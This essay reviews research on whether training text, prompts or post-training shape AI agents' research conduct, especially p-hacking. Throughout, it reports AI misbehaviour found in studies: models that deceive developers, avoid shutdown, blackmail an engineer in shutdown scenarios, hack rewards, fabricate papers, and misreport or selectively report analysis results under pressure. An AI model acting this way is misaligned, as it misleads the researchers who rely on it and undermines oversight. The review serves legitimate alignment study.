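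Lee has not run either experiment. The first would need trials that ended after the models' training cutoff, since the results of older trials may be in the training data. The second changes the prompt, not the training, so it would provide little evidence about reweighting. Lee does cite one study in which chemists improved a language model's predictions of reaction outcomes by including failed reactions in its training data. That supports the idea that a model learns from failures in its training data, at least for predicting reactions.

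All of this concerns beliefs about how often studies succeed, which are separate from habits of analysis. An analyst who is far too optimistic about job-training programmes may still report all ten regressions, while one who knows that most programmes fail may report only the regression that showed an effect. Even if both of Lee's predictions came true, that would not show that models p-hack because of their training text.

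Expecting to find an effect could still encourage p-hacking. An analyst with that expectation may blame a null result on a coding error or a bad control variable and try again. Repeated often enough, this is p-hacking, even if it feels like debugging. It is plausible but unproven that a model's expectations affect its analyses in the same way. A researcher could test this by measuring both on the same data.

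If training text does shape a model's research habits, including more null results would help by teaching the model to treat them as normal. It could also lead the model to miss real effects, as the previous section describes.

### Documents about AI systems changed what models chose

The best evidence that training text can shape a model's conduct comes from research on AI behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

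They created four versions. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they replaced documents about AI with other text, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. In one of these versions, the synthetic documents described AI systems taking misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, and in the other they described AI systems declining to do so.

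To compare the versions, the team wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. It had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of them and held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
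|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding about 1% of well-chosen text cut misaligned choices by four fifths or more. The rate fell from 40% to 6% on the withheld scenarios, so the model had not just memorized answers. But the same language model wrote both sets of scenarios in the same two-option format, so the withheld set only tested generalization to similar cases.

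Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing documents about AI. If the same holds for research papers, a developer should add good examples before trying to remove p-hacked articles, which are also hard to identify. Adding documents about misaligned AI had little effect, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so many. Similarly, a few more p-hacked papers would probably make little difference to a model trained on the existing literature.

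Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, which complicates the simple claim that models adopt whatever behaviour their training text describes. The team suggests that exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

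The documents also worked when the team added them late. In one comparison after post-training, the rate was 13.2% for a model trained on aligned documents throughout and 15.2% for one trained on them only in the last 1% of text-prediction training. The late version used 500 million tokens of synthetic text, as many as open-science papers would contribute to the 50-billion-token midtraining stage in the earlier example. But the synthetic documents averaged only about 740 tokens, so they contained hundreds of thousands of separate cases of an AI facing a choice, while the open-science text would consist of 20,000 papers, each used two or three times.

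The significance of a 1% share also depends on how much other training text covers the same subject. Documents about AI made up roughly a tenth of the ordinary corpus, so the synthetic documents were about a tenth of the model's training text about AI. Scientific papers made up about 5% of Olmo 3's midtraining data. If open-science papers replaced enough ordinary ones to make up 1% of such a stage, they would be a fifth of its scientific papers. By this rough measure, the share proposed for research conduct is at least as large as the one that worked here.

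The study has clear limits. Each version was trained only once, and the models were too weak to act as agents, so the team measured which action a model chose in writing. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, a method developers of leading models now rely on heavily, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

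### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents under more realistic conditions. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and a second on the same amount of misaligned documents. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three then received reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

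On the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The differences between the three models were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three models scored much higher than the earlier ones, so the documents had less room to improve them.

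The pattern did not hold on tests that were less like the training documents. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including one for deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use and one for blackmail. The model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set.

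In the agentic tests, the models could take actions such as falsifying a log or colluding with another agent. Another set of tests gave them coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The model trained on the aligned documents scored best on two of these tests and worst on a third. The three models' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

The agentic results matter most for research conduct. An agent that cheats on an impossible coding problem is much like one that searches for a significant effect in data that has none, because both are under pressure to deliver a result that an honest attempt can't produce. Choosing between two described actions is more like answering a survey about research ethics. If the analogy holds, upweighting open-science papers could improve a model's answers about p-hacking without changing how it analyzes data.

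The two experiments differ in several ways, so the cause of the weaker result is unclear. Tice and colleagues used about 16 times as much synthetic text in their main runs and mixed it into ordinary text. OpenAI used the documents on their own, in one block, and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few. It also tested only fictional scenarios about AI and only one point in training. The results agree in direction on the one kind of test that both experiments used. The main disagreement is therefore about how far the effect spreads, which Tice and colleagues barely tested.

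OpenAI left out safety training on purpose, so nothing in the later stages directly taught good behaviour. If earlier training documents shape behaviour that later training doesn't address, they should have been most likely to have an effect here. But reinforcement learning on coding problems can still shape behaviour, since it rewards any program that passes the tests. Scores on six of the seven chat tests also improved during this stage, regardless of which documents the model had been trained on before.

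OpenAI's researchers tentatively suggest that both sets of documents helped in chat because training on text about AI misconduct may make a model more sensitive to the subject, however the stories end. Similarly, a model might behave better in research because it was trained on a lot of text about p-hacking, including accounts of people who got away with it. To rule this out, an experiment on open-science papers would need a control group trained on as much text about research practice, but with bad practice succeeding.

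Geodesic Research, where several of the Tice team work, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once models go through production post-training. It now studies midtraining combined with early post-training, and tests the resulting models with reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. Its main test model has 120 billion parameters. The group still expects good starting habits to help but no longer treats them as sufficient.

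### How silent later training has to be

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading world where AI dispatchers assign crews to voyages. One group of models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation rules that ignore cost. Each model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. The examples were deliberately consistent with both following the charter and minimizing cost.

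The team then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. A model with about 110 billion parameters that was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the rate fell to 13%.

A model can fall back on what it learned from earlier training text, but a 2% share of contrary examples was enough to stop it. For research conduct, such examples might be a few hundred post-training tasks that rewarded an agent for presenting its most striking result. A developer could easily include them without noticing, because a report that leaves out nine regressions looks the same as an honest one.

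The two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable in conversation. The version that had stopped following the charter could still recall the charter's rules, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as the other version's did. GPT-6-Luna showed the same gap between stating a norm and following it.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter raised adherence to it by 34 percentage points when the later training used examples, but by only 8 points when it used rewards without step-by-step reasoning. When the reward training included reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

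A more encouraging result for research papers comes from a test of whether the documents alone could teach the charter's rules. The team left two rules out of the later examples, and compliance with them still rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank when the team replaced worked examples of the two rules in the documents with general descriptions. Like a worked example, a registered report shows researchers making a plan and keeping to it, so it might affect conduct more than an editorial in favour of preregistration. The evidence is thin, since most of the results come from single training runs in an invented world.

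Unrelated training can weaken a lesson too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favoured the first model, which trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following unrelated to animals, which suggests that later training can erase a habit without contradicting it.

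Whether the lesson is new may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. Models that learn to do this often start misbehaving in unrelated ways. To try to prevent that, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat on coding problems.

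After training on the documents, the model praised reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But the documents made its misalignment after reinforcement learning worse, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on them. In a separate test, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views when they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association much more reliably than they can override an old one.

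Good research practice probably involves both. "Write the plan down first" may be fairly new to a model, or at least not contradicted by its training data. "A null result is a successful study" contradicts most of the papers in that data. If the finding applies to research, a reweighted model might readily adopt preregistration but still treat a non-significant result as a failure to fix.

Other results are more favourable. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models with identical later fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on first. But the evidence so far on whether such effects last through a long stage of training on rewarded tasks is mostly discouraging.

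### Papers describe people, and these documents describe AI systems

The main weakness of the analogy with research papers is that all of these experiments used documents about how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues then addressed the model as an AI assistant and asked what it would do. They attribute their results to the model learning what AI systems are like and acting accordingly when it takes that role. The documents on compassion for animals have the same limitation, because they too presented the value as a trait of AI assistants.

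Registered reports in psychology describe what human psychologists did. A model could learn from thousands of these reports that psychologists preregister their studies, just as it learns that surgeons scrub their hands, without changing how it does its own research. If the effect on its research habits depends on the model treating the text as a description of itself, upweighting these papers might do very little.

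Papers could also influence a model in a way that doesn't depend on self-recognition. When an agent drafts a results section, it is continuing a kind of text that human researchers wrote, usually in the first person plural. It can imitate those researchers without any view about what AI systems do. Chauhan cites evidence that models imitate beliefs in this way, repeating misconceptions that are common in human writing. Imitation should also be stronger for papers than for stories about AI, because a paper is what the agent has to produce.

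But a model can imitate only what the text shows. Imitation should therefore affect the written report most, the choice of analyses less, and the decision to stop after the first null result least, since articles rarely show that decision. Registered reports have an advantage here because they include the approved plan, so a model can learn to compare the analyses in a report with the planned ones. Even then, an agent would need to write its own plan before seeing the data, because imitating these reports when it drafts the results can't replace that step.

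A developer could avoid the problem by rewriting the papers so that an AI agent is the researcher, which would produce synthetic documents much closer to those that Tice and colleagues used. An experiment could train one model on accounts of careful human researchers and another on the same accounts with AI agents in their place. If training made only the second model analyse data more carefully, reweighting existing papers would be the wrong tool.

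## The case that instructions and later training matter more

If current models have already learned how careful research works, extra papers would teach them little, whether the researchers in those papers are human or artificial. On this view, misconduct comes from what people ask for and what post-training rewards. When a user wants a striking result, a model that has been rewarded for pleasing users finds one. Better instructions or rewards would then cost less and work better than changing the corpus.

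If this view is right, agents will analyse data well under neutral instructions and worse when someone asks for a particular result. Several studies from 2026 at least partly support both predictions. They provide less evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because they compared finished models.

### Conduct under neutral instructions

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with increasing pressure for a significant result. They ran each prompt ten times per agent and study, for a total of 640 sessions. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), which summarizes the results, both agents' estimates stayed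 stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct.

These agents clearly knew the norm, and in those sessions they also followed it. Another thousand registered reports could hardly improve on a refusal.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* describes ordinary conduct in more detail. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made 20 independent attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 human teams had tested the same hypothesis in a "many-analysts" study, in which separate teams analyse the same data.

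Claude Code ran about 53 regressions per attempt. Roughly a fifth of its estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, so on average it had about ten results per attempt that it could have presented as support. Yet it declared the hypothesis supported in only 2 of 20 attempts. Codex did so in 3 of 20, and the human teams in 8 of 72.

The agents also planned in more detail than the human teams. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the same study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, reports a median plan length of 1,090 words for Claude Code and 151 for a sample of 20 human teams. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what result would count as support. Eighteen included repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn. None of the sampled human plans mentioned this check, though a 151-word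 plan has little room for such details.

Neither experiment measured what agents do entirely without instructions. Every attempt at the immigration question produced a written plan and a table of the effects from each regression, so the task evidently called for both. Planning ahead and reporting every estimate are two of the main habits that training on open-science papers would teach, and an agent that does both when asked may not do them otherwise.

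Both experiments also used questions with published answers. The agents in the immigration study could search the web and might have found the original null result there. An agent that repeats a published null result looks well behaved regardless of how it usually analyses data. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

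The small number of runs also limits precision. Two supportive verdicts in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 32%.

### What changes when someone asks for a result

The immigration study repeated the task under two further instructions. One told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. The other, the confirmatory instruction described earlier, told it to choose the defensible results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 attempts ended with the verdict "supported".

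| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief in the hypothesis | 5 | 4 |
| Told to select supportive results | 18 | 5 |

The study separates a design layer (the choice of data, variables and regressions) from a verdict layer (the step from estimates to a conclusion). Claude Code's estimates hardly changed under the confirmatory instruction, so the study places the problem in the verdict layer.

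The estimates include every regression an agent ran, not just the ones it emphasized. An agent that runs the same 50 regressions as before but bases its conclusion on the five best would leave the overall distribution unchanged. The result is therefore compatible with the selective reporting that Gunsilius and colleagues found.

The study attributes the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to leaving out decision rules. Under the confirmatory instruction, 12 of the 20 plans stated no rule for reaching a verdict, compared with nine under the neutral instruction. That increase of three is too small to explain 16 additional supportive verdicts. Even if all 12 attempts without a rule ended in support, at least six of the eight with a rule must have too. Under the neutral instruction, none of the 11 attempts with a rule did. Some of the confirmatory rules were looser, and in at least one attempt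 the agent introduced its rule after seeing the estimates. Stating a rule evidently did little to prevent supportive verdicts once the agent was instructed to find support.

Alizadeh and colleagues caution that the shift may reflect instruction-following or how agents handle ambiguous evidence, and is not evidence of intentional deception. If an agent is told to select supportive results and then reports support, it has in a sense done what it was told. Whether the report misleads anyone depends on whether it mentions the instruction.

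Bertran and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They had four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models) analyse three data sets, which covered red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each agent received a hypothesis, the quantity to estimate and one of five personas. One persona was neutral toward the hypothesis, one was doubtful, one was favourable, and two actively looked for support. Across 4,946 runs, agents with the most confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the doubtful one, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. Results for the doubtful and favourable personas differed only modestly.

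In both studies, telling an agent what to believe mattered much less than telling it what to look for. This weakens one argument from the previous section, that a literature full of positive results might encourage p-hacking by teaching models to expect effects. The evidence is indirect, because a belief stated in a prompt is not the same as an expectation learned from millions of documents. Still, if expectations strongly influenced analysis, these prompts should have had a larger effect.

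A model can also misreport results when it doesn't choose the analysis. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instruction, collecting 30 responses for each combination of summary and instruction. Another model compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the response's main factual claim was wrong.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked to look for significance | Asked for harsh criticism |
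|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect due to another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, adequate sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No significant effect, sample too small | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 100% figure describes almost the opposite of p-hacking. Most of these responses declined to claim an effect, but they wrongly called the small study a credible null even though the study could not distinguish no effect from a missed one. Across all 480 responses, the grader found only five that made a result look better than it was. So a request for good news rarely produced a false positive when the model had only finished results to describe.

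Asking the model to be harshly critical did more damage. When told to look only for weaknesses, it explained away a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. Pressure can therefore distort a report in either direction, and a model that has only learned to distrust positive findings would be no more reliable.

The evidence from this experiment is narrow. Each row of the table comes from a single invented data set, so the 30 responses are all based on the same numbers. Balani and Panda do not name the model they tested, and they acknowledge that wording can sway a model acting as a grader.

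The limits of refusal matter more for the general argument. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, some framings weakened the agents' refusals, and the agents then searched systematically for stronger results. Estimates grew most in research designs that left the analyst more choices. The agents had the same knowledge of p-hacking under every prompt, but they seem to have recognized it when the request was explicit and missed or disregarded it when the request looked like something else.

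Resistance in one task may not carry over to another. Codex barely changed its verdicts on immigration, but *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that a confirmatory prompt cut its detection of published results that could not be reproduced from 90% to 60%. Its accuracy on results that could be reproduced rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, as one would expect if the prompt simply made Codex more willing to judge results reproducible. The post's figures are second-hand and come from tests on *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers.

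### How post-training could reward the practice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Balani and Panda cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that assistants shift their answers toward a user's stated beliefs. Sharma and colleagues traced part of this to the human preference data used in post-training, in which people sometimes favored answers that agreed with the user over correct ones.

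The same process could reward selective reporting without anyone intending it. Suppose a person compares two reports on the job-training trial. One describes a clear benefit for women over forty, while the other describes ten regressions and no convincing effect. The person sees neither agent's discarded work and prefers the first report because it is clearer and more useful. Training on many such judgements makes agents more likely to write the first kind of report. An automated scoring program would have the same effect if it rewarded novelty or a definite answer.

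This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on data analysis. The closest evidence concerns arguments with users. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of audit judgements, cites research in which post-training to align models with human preferences made them give way more under sustained pushback, while larger size and reasoning training made them more resistant. Later training can therefore make models either more or less resistant to pressure. The study also cites a drawback of suppressing sycophancy, that models may become worse at changing their minds when the user supplies real evidence. A research assistant that resists pressure to find significant results should still listen when someone points out a miscoded variable.

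Sycophancy is also a loose category. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers apply the term to behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim and praising a user too much. A model that shows little sycophancy on a general test may still p-hack, because it can report the best of ten regressions without flattering the user or saying anything false.

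Differences between developers' models are another clue that instructions and later training matter more. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* describes a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back, while xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper. In Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, Grok-4 resisted some requests at first but in one case supplied a machine-learning paper with invented results.

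Developers probably train on much the same published science, so a difference this large more likely comes from post-training than from the mix of papers. This is only an inference, because the companies do not publish their full training data and the models differ in many other ways. The test also concerned fabrication, which is easier to recognize than a questionable research practice. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for fake data without changing how it chooses among ten valid regressions.

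The software around a model can select results as well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They looked for four failures: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing them. They found several, with varying severity, and detected them far better from logs and code than from the papers alone.

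Such systems run many experiments and decide which ones to develop and write up. If the software keeps the version with the best test score, the published result is too optimistic even when the model describes that version accurately. Reweighting the model's training text would not change the selection rule. Developers would need to change the software, for example by measuring the final version on data not used in the selection.

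Users can select results too. If Claude Code supports the immigration hypothesis in 10% of neutral attempts, a user who runs it ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting at least one supportive report. The user can publish that report and delete the other nine. No change to the model's habits would prevent this, because the model would have behaved well in every session.

### Better instructions as a remedy

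If requests cause much of the problem, changing them is an alternative to changing the corpus. An instruction takes little effort to write, takes effect immediately and works on models whose training data only the developer can change. Reweighting would need to work better than instructions to justify finding, labelling and upweighting thousands of papers.

Asking a model to be honest has shown little measured benefit so far. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the neutral prompt produced one factual error in 120 responses and the honesty prompt produced four, all on the study with too small a sample. The difference may be due to chance. The honesty prompt also cut the average number of hedging words in those responses from 6.8 to 1.6, which suggests that the model responded to a request for plain speaking by sounding more certain. Balani and Panda did not test the honesty prompt in combination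 with pressure for a positive result, where it would be most useful.

Instructions that specify the analysis look more promising. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's documented specification from the football study and let them deviate where they thought it necessary. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. A detailed plan in the prompt can therefore partly substitute for preregistration, though Bertran and colleagues tested only one specification and did not tell the agents to reach a particular conclusion.

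The decision rules in the immigration study show why it matters who writes the analysis plan and when. A plan that the user or journal writes before the analysis constrains an agent more than one the agent writes after learning which answer the user wants. Someone also has to check that the agent kept to the plan, because an agent's account of its search can be wrong, as GPT-6-Luna's was.

Auditing can catch some of what instructions miss. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the complete transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 23% of runs with the neutral persona and 57% with the most confirmation-seeking one. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The rejection rate hardly differed between those two personas for Claude Haiku 4.5 (29% and 32%), but it rose from 29% to 84% for one of the Qwen3 models.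 The auditor was also one of the four models being tested, so it may have missed some of the same problems the analysts did.

The main weakness of prompting is that researchers can leave out the instructions that would constrain them. A careful researcher can ask for a fixed plan and a full list of analyses, but one who wants a significant result will not, and a hurried one may not think of it. Companies can add standing instructions to their products, but users' requests may conflict with them. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts along with their data and code, which would at least let readers see what the agent was told to find.

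The best practical argument for reweighting is that a habit learned in training would not depend on the user remembering to ask for it. This argument holds only if the habit persists when users want something else.

### How much room neutral conduct leaves

For a task with a fixed question, a written plan and a complete table of results, it is reasonable to conclude from the neutral sessions that models have little left to learn. If an agent already behaves well without special instructions, training on more registered reports cannot improve its default behavior by much.

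Many real requests fall between neutral and openly improper. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a "compelling, defensible finding," which a supervisor might request without meaning any harm. Their agents reported significant results in more than half of the data sets without effects, even though the models were newer than those in the other studies. A careful analyst could meet the request by searching widely, reporting the whole search and saying that nothing held up. Models have plenty of room to improve on requests like this one, which leave open how to respond.

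How much this matters depends on how often users give agents confirmatory instructions, which nobody has measured. In the immigration study, Claude Code's rate of supportive verdicts was 10% under neutral instructions and 90% under confirmatory ones. At those rates, if one user in ten made confirmatory requests, those requests would produce half of all supportive verdicts. Both rates come from a single question, with 20 attempts each. The calculation only illustrates that a fairly rare request could outweigh a good default.

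### Pressure may bring out a learned habit

Supporters of reweighting can accept all of these findings and still argue that the habit came from training text. A request for a supportive result gives the agent a goal but does not specify which outcomes to try, when to stop, or how to write the conclusion. The agent probably learned those methods from research articles and analysis code.

The change in Claude Code's verdicts fits this argument quite well. As the previous section noted, imitating articles should affect the write-up most. Human researchers also draw conclusions that go beyond their estimates. Among the 73 teams in the original immigration study, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their stated conclusions. A model could have learned from published articles that a verdict can follow only loosely from a table of regressions.

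Other results in the same study suggest that the agents were not simply imitating human researchers. Human researchers who opposed immigration tended to choose particular measures and countries, and those choices shifted their estimates. Agents told to hold the same belief did not make the same choices, and their average estimates did not shift. Among roughly 857,000 pairings of a regression from one group with one from another, no pair agreed on all 174 recorded decisions. In finance, *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) also found that AI models' results were distributed differently from those of 164 human teams given the same task.

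But an article seldom reveals that its author chose a set of countries for political reasons, so agents could not easily have learned that habit from text. These comparisons show that agents do not reproduce every human bias, but agents may still have learned the biases that are visible in articles, such as overly confident write-ups.

The contrast between Claude Code and Codex is harder to explain with the text-based account. Both models presumably learned from much of the same literature, yet the confirmatory instruction changed 16 verdicts for one and two for the other. Differences in post-training, or in the software that turns each model into an agent, are the more natural explanation. Even so, both models could have the same habit, and it could show up only in the one whose later training makes it more compliant.

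None of these studies can settle the matter, because every finished model combines pretraining, post-training and an agent program. The refusals that Asher and colleagues observed probably depended on both pretraining and post-training, so neither stage alone explains them. A model most likely learns what p-hacking is from pretraining text, while its disposition to refuse a user's request comes mostly from post-training.

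To separate the effects of the two training stages, a developer has to change one and hold the other fixed, as OpenAI's midtraining test did for documents about AI. For research conduct, a developer could give identical post-training to two models that differ only in their mix of papers, then give both neutral, ambiguous and openly improper requests. Current agents already do fairly well on neutral requests and often refuse openly improper ones, so the ambiguous requests would be the most informative, since they leave the model to interpret what a "compelling" finding requires.

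## The case for explaining good practice instead of adding more papers

When someone asks an agent for a "compelling" finding, the agent has to work out what honest analysis requires, and published papers offer limited help. In a registered report, researchers state which outcome they chose and how they tested it. They rarely explain why switching to another outcome would have misled readers, presumably because their readers already know. A model trained on many such reports could learn that careful researchers name a primary outcome without learning what harm this prevents. Such explanations do appear in methodological critiques, but these are the hardest open-science papers to find automatically.

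A third view is that text can change a model's conduct but should give reasons, so developers should write new documents that explain good practice instead of repeating old papers. The evidence comes mainly from three studies published in 2026. They concern ethical dilemmas, everyday preferences and unanswerable questions, so any application to research practice is an inference.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

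*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, but in the scenarios they acted as agents that could send emails. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that, where safety training gave no guidance, the models reverted to what they had learned about AI systems from pretraining text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The case for reweighting also relies on models falling back on what they learned in pretraining.

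The team then trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. In one set, the assistant faced temptations much like those in the tests and declined them. For a second version of this set, the team generated responses using instructions that encouraged openness and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. In a third set, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

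| Added training data | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Assistant advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Demonstrations alone removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, even though they closely resembled the tests. The 3% figure probably overstates the improvement a little, because it comes from the best of several sets of instructions. The result for the advice is more impressive, because it matched the largest set of test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment.

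For research, a plain demonstration would show an agent reporting all ten regressions from the job-training trial. A demonstration with reasons would add that a reader who saw only the best regression would underestimate the chance of a false positive. The equivalent of the advice set would be conversations in which a researcher asks whether to switch to a more favourable outcome and the assistant explains how switching would affect the evidence.

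But these sets differed in more than their reasons. A model drafted each response in the advice set under instructions to follow Anthropic's principles, then reviewed the conversation against the relevant principles and rewrote the response. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the rate with no added training. The unrevised drafts probably contained reasons too, so the quality of the reasoning, or its fit with the principles, seems to matter a great deal. Adding a stock sentence about false positives to every example would probably help little.

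The results in the table support explaining good practice. But all the data are conversations, which developers use in post-training, so the results also support the previous section's view that post-training is the better place to intervene.

### Documents compared with chat data

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, before any chat training. The documents were in formats such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The team added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, because a narrator can describe why a character makes a choice as well as what it does. Training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not simply learned the right answer to the test.

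To test whether format mattered, the team converted each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant answered with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented fewer details about it. On open-ended questions about values, they did only slightly better than models trained on the conversations.

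Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach them how to use those facts. Training on conversations in which an assistant confidently states facts that are new to the model might even teach it to make things up. On this explanation, documents have an advantage over conversations when the content is new. P-hacking is not new to current models, so the advantage might be smaller for documents about research practice.

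A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and found a similar division. Documents were much more effective than conversations alone at teaching the model to list the desired traits. Conversations improved behaviour on all the alignment tests, including multi-turn and agentic ones. Documents improved it on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. The team spent many weeks of staff time before documents helped at all, and its early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities.

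In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the effects in OpenAI's test tended to disappear after reasoning training. The type of reinforcement learning may explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which the documents also encourage.

### How documents change the lesson of an example

Reasons can also determine what a model learns from later demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested this with a method called model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They first trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents that discussed the spec and the reasons for it. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, the model on a smaller set of conversations that demonstrated the desired behaviour.

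In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons, one because they were affordable and the other because they were associated with American culture. They trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held on average over four training runs. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

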